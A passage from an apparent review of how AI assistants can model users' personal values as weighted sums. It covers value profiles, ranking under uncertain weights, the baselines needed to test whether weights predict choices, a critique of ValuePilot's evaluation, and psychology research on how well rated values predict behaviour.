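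Up to 53% of real users have no single dominant value, according to research that Yehudai and colleagues cite. The researchers also ran a test closer to an assistant's situation, in which the model saw a completed values questionnaire instead of a description. Average agreement with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the change varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. So even if a model can play a person whose priorities the prompt spells out, a designer can't assume it will work out those priorities from the person's raw answers.

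### Stating a value and not acting on it

Asking a model which values apply is a poor way to predict what it will do. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) gave models requests for advice and asked them to label each of Schwartz's ten values as one to encourage (+1), discourage (-1) or treat neutrally (0) in their response. The models then wrote the advice, either straight away or after four steps of written reasoning. An automatic judge labelled the values in the advice, and the researchers compared its labels with the models' own.

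Across all 4,941 scenarios, GPT-4o had an agreement score of 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random labels score about 0.30. On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning first lowered agreement by about 0.04 for three of the four models and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A second measure makes the size of the gap easier to picture:

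D = (1 / 2K) · Σⱼ |vⱼ - aⱼ|

Here v is the stated label, a is the label in the advice and K is the number of values (ten). Without reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 0.169, or about 3.4 steps in total across the ten values, where a change from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step. The gap between statement and advice is considerable, but reasoning widened it only slightly, to 3.6 steps.

Some of the gap may come from the way the study measures it. A model can list six values as deserving encouragement and then write a short reply with room for two. The measure treats a value missing from the advice as neutral, so the other four count as disagreements. The judge's labels also matched people's only moderately well (a kappa of about 0.62). Still, the omissions followed a pattern. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of the advice, while security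 and universalism were more likely to be included. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found much the same imbalance when they tried to steer a model towards users' values.

Rakshit and colleagues found that checking and rewriting the final reply improved agreement more reliably than correcting the reasoning. The checker and the measure of agreement used the same kind of automatic judge, so human readers would need to confirm the improvement. The study concerned the models' own stated values, but a recommendation could also conflict with a user's profile. An assistant might correctly report that its user puts achievement first and then recommend turning down a promotion because the hours are long. To catch this, a designer has to compare the profile with the final recommendation.

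### Choosing without fixed weights

Every method so far assumes that the profile is right. López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, object to fixing the weights in advance, because whoever sets them introduces a bias and different experts set them differently. In the approach they build on, weights may vary within a permitted set W, and each action gets its lowest and highest possible total:

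L(a) = min over w in W of Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ(a)

U(a) = max over w in W of Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ(a)

If W contains every set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1, the extremes are an action's worst and best single scores. The camera then ranges from -0.6 to 0.8, the wearable alarm from -0.1 to 0.5 and no device from -0.4 to 0.4. These ranges show that the camera is the riskiest choice for someone whose values are unknown. They don't determine which device to buy, and they would be the same for every user.

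The ranges become more useful when W reflects what the user has said. Suppose the woman's weight for family closeness is 0.2, her weight for safety is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the rest is on privacy. The camera now scores between 0.14 and 0.28, the wearable alarm between 0.16 and 0.22, and no device between -0.08 and 0. An assistant could rule out having no device without knowing her exact weights, and ask her to choose between the other two.

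Comparing ranges can also hide a clear answer. In the earlier practice example, the woman preferred the wearable alarm both to the camera and to no device, which put her privacy weight between 0.375 and 0.643. Suppose a shop now offers a motion sensor that scores 0.6 on safety, -0.3 on privacy and 0.1 on family closeness. Across all the weights that fit her two choices, the sensor's total runs from 0.02 to 0.26 and the wearable alarm's from 0.07 to 0.28, so the ranges overlap almost completely. But the sensor's lead over the wearable alarm at any given weights is

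0.1 · (w_safety + w_closeness) - 0.2 · w_privacy = 0.1 - 0.3 · w_privacy

This is negative whenever her privacy weight is above one third. The wearable alarm is therefore better for every profile that fits her choices, so the assistant can reject the sensor without asking another question. To find this out, the assistant has to compare both devices at the same weights.

López-García and colleagues' own method, Rankzzy, also allows for uncertainty in the scores by using fuzzy numbers. Instead of scoring the camera at exactly -0.6 on privacy, a designer could say that any score from -0.7 to -0.5 fits fully and that the fit falls gradually to zero at -0.9 and -0.3. This would suit scores from a network that is off by 0.19 on average. The researchers report that Rankzzy needs less computation on large problems and ranks well compared with existing methods, but these results don't show whether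 it matches what a particular person would choose.

Even without fixed weights, someone has to decide which weights W permits, and an assistant that must act without asking has to reduce each range to a single number. If it takes the midpoints of the widest ranges, the wearable alarm gets 0.2, the camera 0.1 and no device 0. A cautious assistant that compares only the lowest totals also chooses the wearable alarm, while one that compares only the highest chooses the camera. For a decision that can wait, an assistant could use the ranges to check whether the uncertainty affects the choice, and ask the user only when it does.

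## Testing whether the weights predict choices

To test whether a person's weights predict their choices, a researcher sets the weights, uses them to predict held-out choices, and counts the correct predictions. The count means little unless the researcher also works out how many predictions would have been right without the weights. For example, if most people would share the last of the orange juice, an assistant can predict that a particular user will share it without knowing anything about that user's values.

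### Fixing the weights first

The weights and everything else that affects the predictions must be final before anyone looks at the test choices. This includes the action scores, the conversion from ratings to weights and any constants in the formula. Suppose a designer tries five conversions on the same 20 choices, each between two products, and reports the one that fits best. If all five did no better than independent coin tosses, the best would still get about 63% right on average.

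*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* describes a way to avoid this. The researchers divided the participants into ten groups and predicted which AI responses each group's members would rate higher. For each group, they used only the other nine to estimate everything people have in common, such as how much they like long answers. Information about the individual came from that person's own statements or from their other conversations. One version used only earlier conversations, because a real assistant can't learn from choices its user hasn't made yet.

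It also matters whether the system was trained on data from the same person. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. For users who also appeared in the training data, their own history raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with a similar user's history. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points (95% interval -1.1 to 2.2). The model may have learned to recognise the users in its training data, which would not help an assistant with a new user.

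### Reported, hypothetical and observed choices

Reported behaviour, such as how often someone locks the windows at night, is the easiest outcome to collect. But people draw on the same memory and self-image when they report their behaviour as when they rate their values. A woman who thinks of herself as careful may rate safety highly and also remember locking the windows more often than she did, so her two answers would agree regardless of how often she locks them.

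Hypothetical choices let the researcher give everyone the same options and make the values conflict. But people may act differently when the consequences are real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that real moral decisions could sharply contradict the ones people made in imagined scenarios. Adding context to the scenarios brought the answers closer to real behaviour. Emotion may explain part of the gap. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that people who calmly imagine a situation misjudge how their feelings would change what they do.

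The review *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?* lists conditions that bring hypothetical and real decisions closer together, including real consequences for the person deciding, the involvement of people they have long-term relationships with, and less left to the imagination. The older woman's choice of a fall alarm would therefore be a better test if she could handle the devices, see their prices and know that she might receive the one she picks.

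Researchers also need several choices from each person. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports mixed evidence on whether answers to moral dilemmas predict behaviour, and points out that many studies compared a single answer with a single act. A single answer or act contains a lot of random error, so the measured link between them could be weaker than the real one.

Observed behaviour avoids the problem of imagined consequences, but records of it are often incomplete. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) uses over 110,000 real choices by 1,000 people about which Facebook pages to follow. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of each user, including ten of these pages, and had it choose between two others the user also followed. This suited the study's aim of testing whether AI agents make people's choices less distinctive, but it could not test accuracy because neither answer could be wrong. Logs usually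 record what people picked but seldom what they saw and turned down. A weighted sum predicts a choice among alternatives, so testing it also requires a record of the rejected options.

The researcher has to choose the outcome in advance because different outcomes can lead to opposite conclusions about the weights. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants chose among three AI advisers, two of which recommended the side of the dilemma that the participant's values favoured. Those two got 60% of the choices, less than the 67% expected from random picking. The most popular adviser, with 40%, argued from the participant's own values for the opposite decision. If the choice of adviser were the test, the weights would have failed. But people may want to hear a good argument against what they are about to do, and Park and colleagues explicitly did not use the scores to predict what participants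 would decide.

The metric should match the assistant's job. If the assistant will take one action on the user's behalf, the share of correct first choices matters most. The order of the top few actions also matters if it will offer a shortlist. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, weights learned from a participant's other ratings improved predictions of how many points the participant would give each response. They did not detectably improve predictions of which response the participant would rate higher, which is what an assistant needs to predict if it only has to pick one.

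### What to compare the weights with

Each baseline in the table is a prediction made without the person's own weights. If their own weights predict better than a baseline, the researcher can reject one alternative explanation for the correct predictions.

| Baseline | Explanation to reject |
|---|---|
| Chance | The predictions are guesses |
| Equal weights | The action scores are enough, because people choose whatever serves the most values |
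| The average person's weights | Everyone has much the same priorities |
| Another person's weights | Any realistic profile would do as well |
| Demographics | Age, gender or living situation already carries the information |
| A strong pooled model, fitted to everyone together with no information about the individual | Most people choose the same things, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the listed values |

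Chance is usually too low a baseline. In Romanova and colleagues' task, guessing at random among 15 categories would be right about 7% of the time, but always naming the most common category is right 48% of the time.

Equal weights can also be a weak baseline. Suppose 100 people choose between the camera and the wearable alarm, and 80 choose the wearable. With the action scores used at the start, equal weights give the camera 0.17 and the wearable 0.13, so they predict the camera for everyone and are correct for 20 people. An average profile of 0.4 for safety, 0.4 for privacy and 0.2 for family closeness predicts the wearable for everyone and is correct for 80. If people's own weights predict 82 choices correctly, they are 62 percentage points more accurate than equal weights but only 2 points more accurate than the average profile.

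Swapping in another person's weights tests whether the weights contain any personal information. If they don't, a stranger's weights should predict someone's choices as well as their own do, on average. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reassigns the stated priorities among the participants 1,000 times. When the researchers measured the attributes from the text of the responses, the link between priorities and ratings was not reliably stronger for the correct pairing than for the random ones (p = 0.17).

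Beating a stranger's weights does not show that a person's own weights are worth collecting. If people's profiles scatter around a common average, the squared distance between two random people's profiles is, on average, twice the squared distance between one person's profile and the average. A stranger's profile can therefore do worse than the average profile, and a comparison with strangers alone would exaggerate the benefit of asking. Romanova and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with reading histories:

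| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Invented history, made of other users' articles with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Using the user's own history gave results 10.1 points better than using a random user's, but only 2.3 points better than using no history. Most of the 10.1-point gap arose because a random user's history made the results worse than having none. The model trained without histories is equivalent to the average profile in a test of weights, because both are the best a designer could do without asking the user.

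The presence of a profile can also affect a result. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator compared chatbot responses written with and without a user profile. It preferred the response written without one in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift. The other 43% did not depend on the profile matching the user, but would have looked like personalisation without the scrambled profile for comparison.

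A stranger may also differ from the user in age or household, so a stricter test picks strangers who are similar in both. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a comparable control for text histories, which replaces a user's records with other people's records on similar content. The researchers rejected any record if they could not find three close matches for it.

Demographics are a useful baseline because an assistant may already have them, but they often predict little. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a language model used users' occupation, living arrangements and relationships to predict how they wanted an assistant to interact with them. It got 46.4% of these preferences right, compared with 46.2% when it had no information about the user and 45.2% by chance. The test included only four users, all adapted from fictional characters. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared demographics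 with richer profiles for 430 people and found that the richer profiles made some language models more accurate about individuals and others less accurate.

A strong pooled model is often the hardest baseline to beat. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a recommender that used written user profiles scored 0.542 at finding an item the user had chosen in a list with 99 others, where guessing would score about 0.5. Ranking the items by popularity, with no information about the user, scored 0.697. The pooled model in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. The most useful kinds of personal information added 0.13 points, while a better pooled model added 1.11. A researcher who started with a poor pooled model could easily have credited personal information with gains that a better pooled model would have produced.

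### ValuePilot's test

Luo and colleagues tested whether ValuePilot could use the 40 participants' ratings to predict how each of them ranked the actions in the 11 main scenarios. They gave several language models the same task, along with definitions of the values and two participants' ratings and rankings as examples.

They compared rankings with a metric they call order-sensitive similarity. They calculated the share of actions that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averaged these shares. Suppose a person ranks four actions A, B, C, D and the system predicts B, A, C, D. The top actions differ, so the first share is 0, but the top two, three and four contain the same actions, so the other shares are 1 and the similarity is 0.75. If the system had swapped C and D instead, the similarity would be 0.92. The metric penalises mistakes near the top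 more heavily, which makes sense for an assistant that will probably carry out the first action on its list.

Scores on this metric look high even for poor predictions, because the full lists always match. A completely reversed ranking of four actions still scores 0.42. For a random ranking of n actions, each of the person's top d actions has a probability of d/n of appearing in the predicted top d. The expected share at depth d is therefore d/n, and averaging over all the depths gives

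chance similarity = (1/n) · Σ d/n = (n + 1) / (2n)

where d runs from 1 to n. This is 62.5% for four actions, 60% for five and 58.3% for six. The questionnaire has four scenarios with four actions, four with five and three with six, so the chance level for the whole test is 60.5%. For the first choice alone, it is 20.9%.

The table restates the results relative to these levels. The "gain" columns show each method's result on a scale from chance (0%) to perfect prediction (100%).

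| Method | Ranking similarity | Gain | First choice correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Action scores only | 60.23% | -1% | 32.27% | 14% |
| ValuePilot without the user's weights | 61.07% | 2% | 31.82% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 69.23% | 22% | 38.01% | 22% |
| ValuePilot | 73.16% | 32% | 46.14% | 32% |

A similarity of 73.16% is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect prediction, though 100% is unrealistic because people do not always choose the same way twice. ValuePilot correctly predicted the user's first choice in 203 of 440 rankings, so an assistant acting on its predictions would have chosen a different action more than half the time.

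Without the user's weights, ValuePilot ranked the actions barely better than chance. It still predicted 140 of the 440 first choices correctly, compared with about 92 expected from guessing. Equal weights favour actions that serve several values at once, and these may be popular with almost everyone.

The printed formula for this version removes the weights only from the final sum. It appears to keep the step that adjusts each action score to the user's ratings, so some personal information may remain. The version with action scores alone uses no ratings and gives nearly the same results. Either way, adding the ratings clearly helped ValuePilot reproduce these rankings.

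#### Whose priorities were they?

Both reduced versions treat all six values equally, so the improvement could come from differences between people's priorities or from priorities that most participants share. If nearly everyone put happiness above curiosity, using one average profile for everyone could have produced much of the improvement. The participants' ratings varied widely, which makes it less likely that shared priorities explain all of it. But ratings can vary widely between people even when some values have higher average ratings than others.

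Luo and colleagues report no run with the average profile or with another participant's ratings, though they could do both with their existing data. For each participant, they could average the other 39 profiles or try them one at a time. They could also use a simple pooled model that predicts each person's ranking from the average ranking by the other 39 people. This model might do very well in the orange juice scenario if most participants would share the juice.

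#### How independent were the rankings?

Participants re-rated the six values just before the test and, as in the practice scenarios, ticked each action's values before ranking the actions. Luo and colleagues write that participants ranked the actions based on their value scores, but the printed question is only how willing or likely they would be to take each action. Someone who had just rated intimacy 0.9 and ticked it for cooking together could put that action first to be consistent. Part of the match may therefore show that people can apply their stated values when prompted, and they might choose differently in everyday life, without the form.

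The scenarios also asked participants to imagine being someone else, such as a professional triathlete who has just finished training and reads about a burglary nearby, a middle school student who likes astronomy, or a teenager living in a villa. A participant who doesn't care much about exercise might still choose grilled meat because a triathlete would. Participants' ratings described their own daily lives, so predictions based on those ratings could fail in these scenarios even if they would be accurate for choices participants make at home.

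#### How certain are the differences?

The test choices were not fully held out, because the researchers had tuned the 0.3 in ValuePilot's formula to human choices. This probably explains only a small part of the result, but it gave ValuePilot an advantage over the language models. ValuePilot's lead also depends on which models it is compared with. In an earlier version of the study, the best rival was GPT-4o-mini, with 66.63% similarity and 34.77% of first choices. Adding GPT-5 reduced the lead in similarity from 6.5 to 3.9 points, and later models might reduce it further.

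The reported margins for first choices are ±4.09 points for ValuePilot and ±3.81 for GPT-5, so the two ranges come close to overlapping. The margin for action scores alone is ±0.58, although sampling error for a share of 440 answers should be about two points. The margins therefore probably do not all measure how much the results would change with a new group of people. The 440 answers are also not fully independent, because each person gave 11 and everyone saw the same 11 scenarios. Just over half of the participants were students and three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not carry over to an older woman choosing a fall alarm.

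### A test that would settle the matter

A better test could start by asking 300 adults of different ages to rate their values once. Before collecting any choices, the researchers would publish the formula, its constants and action scores provided by people outside the study. Two weeks after the rating, each participant would make 30 choices between two household products or actions in their own life, with no mention of values. The researchers would pick one of these choices at random and carry it out, for example by delivering the chosen product. They would ask participants to repeat a few choices later to see how consistent they are. A separate group would make the same choices without rating their values, which would show whether the rating had influenced the first group's choices.

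The researchers would then compare how well each person's choices are predicted by their own weights, the average of everyone else's weights, the weights of a stranger of similar age and household, and a pooled model trained on other people's choices. In the comparison with the average, only choices where the two profiles predict different options are informative. If the profiles disagree on a fifth of choices, 9,000 choices give a standard error of about half a percentage point for the difference in accuracy, or somewhat more because each person contributes 30 choices. That is precise enough to detect a two-point improvement. With 440 choices, the standard error would be about two points, so the test could easily miss an improvement of that size.

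If people's own weights predict their choices better than equal weights do, but no better than the average profile does, a designer could give every user the average profile and drop the questionnaire.

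## Whether rated values predict what people do

Psychologists usually run a simpler test than the one just proposed. They check whether the people who rate a value more highly also act on it more often. They report the result as a correlation, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise exactly in step. Most of these correlations are positive but modest, and their size depends on how the researchers chose the behaviours and who reported them.

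### Behaviours chosen to match a value

The easiest way to find a link between values and behaviour is to list acts that ought to express each value and ask people how often they do them. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, related the ten original values to common behaviours in three studies. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally linked. The older woman's choice of a fall alarm depends mostly on safety and her family, which correspond roughly to security and benevolence, two of the values with the weakest links.

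Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to 532 people, most of them students. Participants also reported how often in the past year they had done each of 85 acts, such as keeping a promise to a friend. For 13 of the 19 values, the strongest correlation was with the acts meant to express that value or a neighbouring one on the circle. If the strongest correlation fell at random among the 19 sets of acts, about three values would meet this standard. The researchers had dropped 22 of the acts because they also fitted other values, which probably made the match look closer. Some acts also nearly restate the value, so people partly give the same answer twice when they say that excitement matters to them and then report looking for exciting activities to break up their routine.

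*Value Tradeoffs Propel and Inhibit Behavior* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2017), a study in four countries, found that values on one side of the circle promote a behaviour while those on the opposite side inhibit it. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021) note in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* that the promoting values had stronger and more consistent correlations with behaviour.

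The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which might serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A Polish survey of 703 people by Skimina and colleagues makes it possible to check this. The researchers correlated centred value scores with how often people attended a religious service, controlling for age and gender. Their questionnaire splits most of these values in two.

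| Value | Expected direction | Correlation with attending services |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | + | 0.33 |
| Security (society, personal) | + | 0.15, -0.03 |
| Conformity (rules, other people) | + | 0.11, 0.08 |
| Benevolence (dependability, caring) | + | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Hedonism | - | -0.20 |
| Stimulation | - | -0.13 |
| Self-direction (action, thought) | - | -0.12, -0.04 |

All but one of the correlations have the expected sign, but with 703 people a correlation below about 0.075 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for benevolence is weak. The frequency scale also stopped at "more than ten times in the past year", which groups weekly and monthly churchgoers together and probably lowers all the correlations.

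The negative figures in the table are partly a result of centring. Each person's centred scores sum to zero, so if one value goes up with churchgoing, others have to go down. But if the drop that offsets tradition's 0.33 were spread evenly, each of the other 18 values would fall by only about 0.02. Hedonism's -0.20 is ten times that, so it is evidence that people who give pleasure a higher priority go to church less. The evidence on self-direction in action is less secure, because its negative link with religious practices disappeared when Skimina and colleagues used uncentred ratings.

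Myyry and colleagues asked 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal about helpful acts and various kinds of wrongdoing. Only the contrast between concern for others and self-interest predicted helping. Wrongdoing was predicted by both that contrast and how the students rated conformity against hedonism. The weight a user gives to pleasure could therefore help an assistant predict whether they will break a rule, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether they will help a neighbour.

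*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. It found that a focus on others went with more helpful and less antisocial behaviour and attitudes almost everywhere. A focus on oneself tended to go with more helpful and more antisocial behaviour and attitudes, but its links with helping varied widely between countries. A meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, compares the values behind helping and antisocial behaviour to explain the motives for each. Both kinds of study are better at explaining behaviour in general than at predicting one person's next act. In a sample of 176,216, a correlation of 0.01 would be four standard errors from zero but too weak to help an assistant predict what someone will do.

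### Behaviour that nobody chose for its link to values

Skimina and colleagues asked people how often they had done each of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to betting on sport. The acts came from an existing inventory and were not chosen to match the values. Most correlations between values and single acts were weak. The highest was 0.37, between tradition and listening to or watching religious programmes. Buying a book correlated at 0.32 with self-direction in thought.

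Donating to charity had a correlation of -0.01 with both kinds of benevolence and 0.05 with concern for equality and justice. The benevolence result is less surprising given that Schwartz's theory defines benevolence as care for family and friends. But these data give almost no support for having an assistant donate on a user's behalf because the user scored high on benevolence.

The researchers also took the ten acts most closely related to each value and added them up. These totals had correlations of 0.25 to 0.45 with the values, and 0.32 on average. Without the controls for age and gender, the average was 0.37. Adding up helps because many things besides values affect any single act, such as the weather or an invitation, and they partly cancel out over many acts. If each of k acts has a correlation of r with the value and the acts have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the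 correlation for the total is

R = k · r / √(k + k(k - 1) · ρ)

If a person's rated values correlate at r = 0.15 with each single act, and the acts correlate at ρ = 0.2 with one another, the values correlate at R = 0.28 with the total of ten acts. Values can therefore predict a year of behaviour about twice as well as they predict one act. The lower correlation applies to an assistant buying an alarm, because it has to get a single act right.

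The average of 0.32 is also inflated, because the researchers chose the ten acts from the same data they then used to calculate it. If none of the 209 acts were correlated with a value or with each other, the ten largest correlations in a sample of 703 would still average about 0.09 by chance, and the total of those ten acts would correlate at about 0.27 with the value. Real acts are correlated with each other, which lowers the chance figure, and the correlations of 0.45 for tradition and for self-direction in thought are well above it. But the correlations of 0.25 for tolerance and for face (protecting one's public image) could be mostly luck, and Skimina and colleagues saw no clear pattern for these two values. The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing the acts in one half of the sample and testing them in the other.

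### Who reports the behaviour

All of these correlations come from people describing both their values and their own behaviour. Anything that affects both answers, such as a woman's picture of herself as careful, raises the correlation. Psychologists call this shared-method bias. If a share m of the variation in each measure comes from such a common tendency, and the tendency is unrelated to the rest, then

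observed correlation = (1 - m) · true correlation + m

A true correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.32 when m is 0.15. Skimina and colleagues reduced the risk of this inflation by asking about values about two weeks after asking about behaviour and having participants sign with nicknames. Yang and colleagues collected the two questionnaires together.

Other people's reports avoid this bias. According to Myyry and colleagues, values are more closely linked to what people say they did than to what they did or what others report about them. Some of that drop must come from removing shared-method bias, but not necessarily all of it. A husband doesn't see how his wife treats her colleagues, so his report contains other errors, which push the correlation below its true value. The true correlation probably lies between the figures for self-reports and for other people's reports.

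Logging behaviour as it happens avoids the problem of faulty memory. In a second study, Skimina and colleagues had 374 people answer questions on their phones seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants wrote down what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them while doing it. Because the ratings concerned the activity, the study doesn't show how behaviour correlates with a person's general priorities. The shared-method problem also remains, since the same person described the activity and rated the values behind it in one sitting. Researchers could fix this by having people fill in a values questionnaire some weeks earlier and testing whether their answers predict the logged behaviour.

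Economic games let researchers record choices directly, and the best of them pay participants according to what they choose. Heilman and Kusev (2020), in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, used a similar task with hypothetical money. After filling in the values questionnaire, 63 adults chose repeatedly among nine ways of dividing the money between themselves and someone else. Self-transcendence had a correlation of 0.26 with generosity, and the other three broad groups of values had no significant link with it. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.48, so the link could be too weak to be useful or stronger than any in the Polish survey. Among the 46 people classed as prosocial, values did not predict whether they wanted equal shares or the largest combined total. Heilman and Kusev cite a review of values in economic exchange tasks that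 found a positive link between self-transcendence and helpful behaviour in only some of the tasks.

One explanation for the mixed results is that the same choice can serve opposite values. In a game, one player may give money to a partner out of concern, and another because they expect a generous return. Skimina and colleagues describe research by Lönnqvist and colleagues, who call such behaviour value-ambivalent and expect it not to correlate with values, because the two groups cancel each other out. Both players would still be acting on their values. A weighted sum can represent this by giving the act a positive score on both values, but it then has to predict giving by people with quite different profiles.

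The correlations of 0.32 for recalled acts and 0.26 for choices about money are not directly comparable, because the studies used different values, people and tasks. The interval around 0.26 also easily includes 0.32. Only a study that measured the same people's behaviour in all four ways could show how much the correlation falls from one measure to the next.

### When a value guides an action

The distinction between value traits and value states implies that a value has to come to mind before it can guide an action. The older woman may put privacy first and still accept a camera if the shop assistant talks only about falls. If her daughter mentions over lunch that the camera uploads video, she will take privacy into account. Her general rating for privacy is the same on both occasions, so it can't predict the difference. An AI assistant that scores every option on every value may therefore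 be better at predicting what she would choose with all her values in mind than what she does choose in the shop.

People also have to believe that the act expresses the value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 1,724 people (*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, 2019). Participants read a text that described a possible behaviour as serving a value, as working against it, or neutrally. They then said how they felt about the behaviour and whether they intended to do it. The link between their values and these answers, including its direction, depended strongly on what they believed about the behaviour. In the researchers' example, someone who cares about nature will like electric cars if they believe the cars help the environment and dislike them if they believe the cars harm it.

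A person's belief about whether an act serves or violates a value is their own action score in the weighted sum. A study that ignores these beliefs gives everyone the same score, which weakens the correlation between weights and behaviour. Suppose a share q of people believe that an act serves a value, the rest believe that it violates the value just as much, and these beliefs are unrelated to the weight people give the value. The average effect of the weight on behaviour is then 2q - 1 times its effect among those who believe the act serves the value. If 70% think a camera makes them safer and 30% think it makes them equally less safe because burglars could hack it, the measured effect of safety is 40% of its effect among the first group. If people are evenly split, the measured effect is zero, even though everyone is acting on the value of safety.

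These beliefs vary by country. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite work showing that people in Brazil see saving water as a typical way to protect the environment, while people in the United Kingdom think of how they travel. A meta-analysis summarised in Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* also found that the link between attitudes and values depends on where people live. Low correlations are therefore partly due to flaws in the action scores, which is another reason to ask users how they see each option. However, the experiment measured intentions, which people don't always carry out.

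Norms, habits or other people sometimes determine what someone does, regardless of her values. Participants in the phone study said that 31% of their activities had been imposed by someone else or by circumstances, and the researchers left these out of the analysis. An AI assistant can't ignore such activities, because its user may have to attend a meeting that serves none of her values.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains why benevolence and security are only weakly linked to behaviour. If everyone is expected to help a sick relative, people who care little about helping will do it too. Later evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that the four-country study confirmed this claim only in Italy, and that another attempt to replicate it failed. But Myyry and colleagues cite several studies in which people who valued conformity were less likely to act on their other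 values.

Some of the pattern may arise because people differ less in how they rate the values nearly everyone admires, and a narrower spread of ratings lowers correlations. In Yang and colleagues' sample, ratings of caring for people close to oneself had a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.95 for stimulation. Narrowing the spread by that much would lower a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.31, even if the value guided each person's behaviour just as strongly. That drop is too small to turn a strong link into a marginal one, but it would be a reason not to treat a low correlation for benevolence as proof that kindness comes entirely from social pressure.

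### What is left once people find an option attractive

In Feather's *Values, Valences, and Choice* (1995), participants read about hypothetical situations with two possible courses of action, each expressing different values. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, participants' values were related both to how attractive they found each option and to which one they chose, but values had no effect on the choice once Feather controlled for attractiveness.

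If attractiveness measures an option's weighted total, a weighted-sum model predicts that values will have no further effect on choice once attractiveness is held constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation is 0.3 between a value and attractiveness, and 0.6 between attractiveness and choice. If values affect choice only by making options attractive, the value's correlation with choice should be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and it should fall to zero once attractiveness is held constant. A remaining effect would be more worrying than none, because values would then have to influence choice in some way the formula leaves out.

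The result is consistent with values influencing choices, but it isn't strong evidence of how they do so. People rate an option's attractiveness while considering that same choice, so the rating may reflect almost anything that influences the decision, including habit or a wish to please the researcher. They may also call an option attractive because they have already decided on it. An experiment would be more convincing if it changed how relevant an option seemed to a value and then measured both attractiveness and choice.

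The study's practical lesson is that asking the woman how attractive she finds each alarm would predict her purchase better than asking about her values. An assistant would use weights because it can't ask about every option, but in the invented example this means working with a correlation of 0.18 instead of 0.6.

### From a correlation to a hit rate

A correlation can be converted into the share of two-option choices an assistant would predict correctly. Suppose that the value rating and people's leaning towards one of the options together follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that half of all people choose each option. The assistant predicts the first option for everyone whose rating is above the median and the second for everyone else. Then

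hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the rating and the leaning, and arcsin is in radians.

| Link | Correlation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for equality and justice, donating to charity | 0.05 | 52% |
| Self-transcendence, dividing hypothetical money | 0.26 | 58% |
| Average value, total of its ten closest acts | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tradition, attending religious services | 0.33 | 61% |
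| Tradition, total of its ten closest acts | 0.45 | 65% |

A typical correlation of about 0.3 therefore raises correct predictions from 50 to 60 in 100. In the rows with totals, the prediction is whether someone does such things more or less than most people do. Predicting a single act would be harder.

Assuming an even split makes ratings look more useful than they are when most people choose the same option. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 people chose the wearable alarm over the camera. An assistant using a correlation of 0.3 should predict the camera only for the roughly one person in 400 whose rating is at least 2.8 standard deviations from the mean in the camera's favour. For everyone else, it should still predict the alarm, and the rating changes only how confident it should be.

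In another way, the table understates how well values predict behaviour, since each row uses one value and an assistant would combine several. The gain from combining may be small when the values overlap. For example, churchgoing has a correlation of 0.33 with tradition and -0.20 with hedonism. Assuming the two values correlate at -0.3, using both raises the correlation only from 0.33 to 0.35. Values that bear on the choice independently would add more, and so would action scores that reflect what the person believes about the options.

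### Do people know their own weights?

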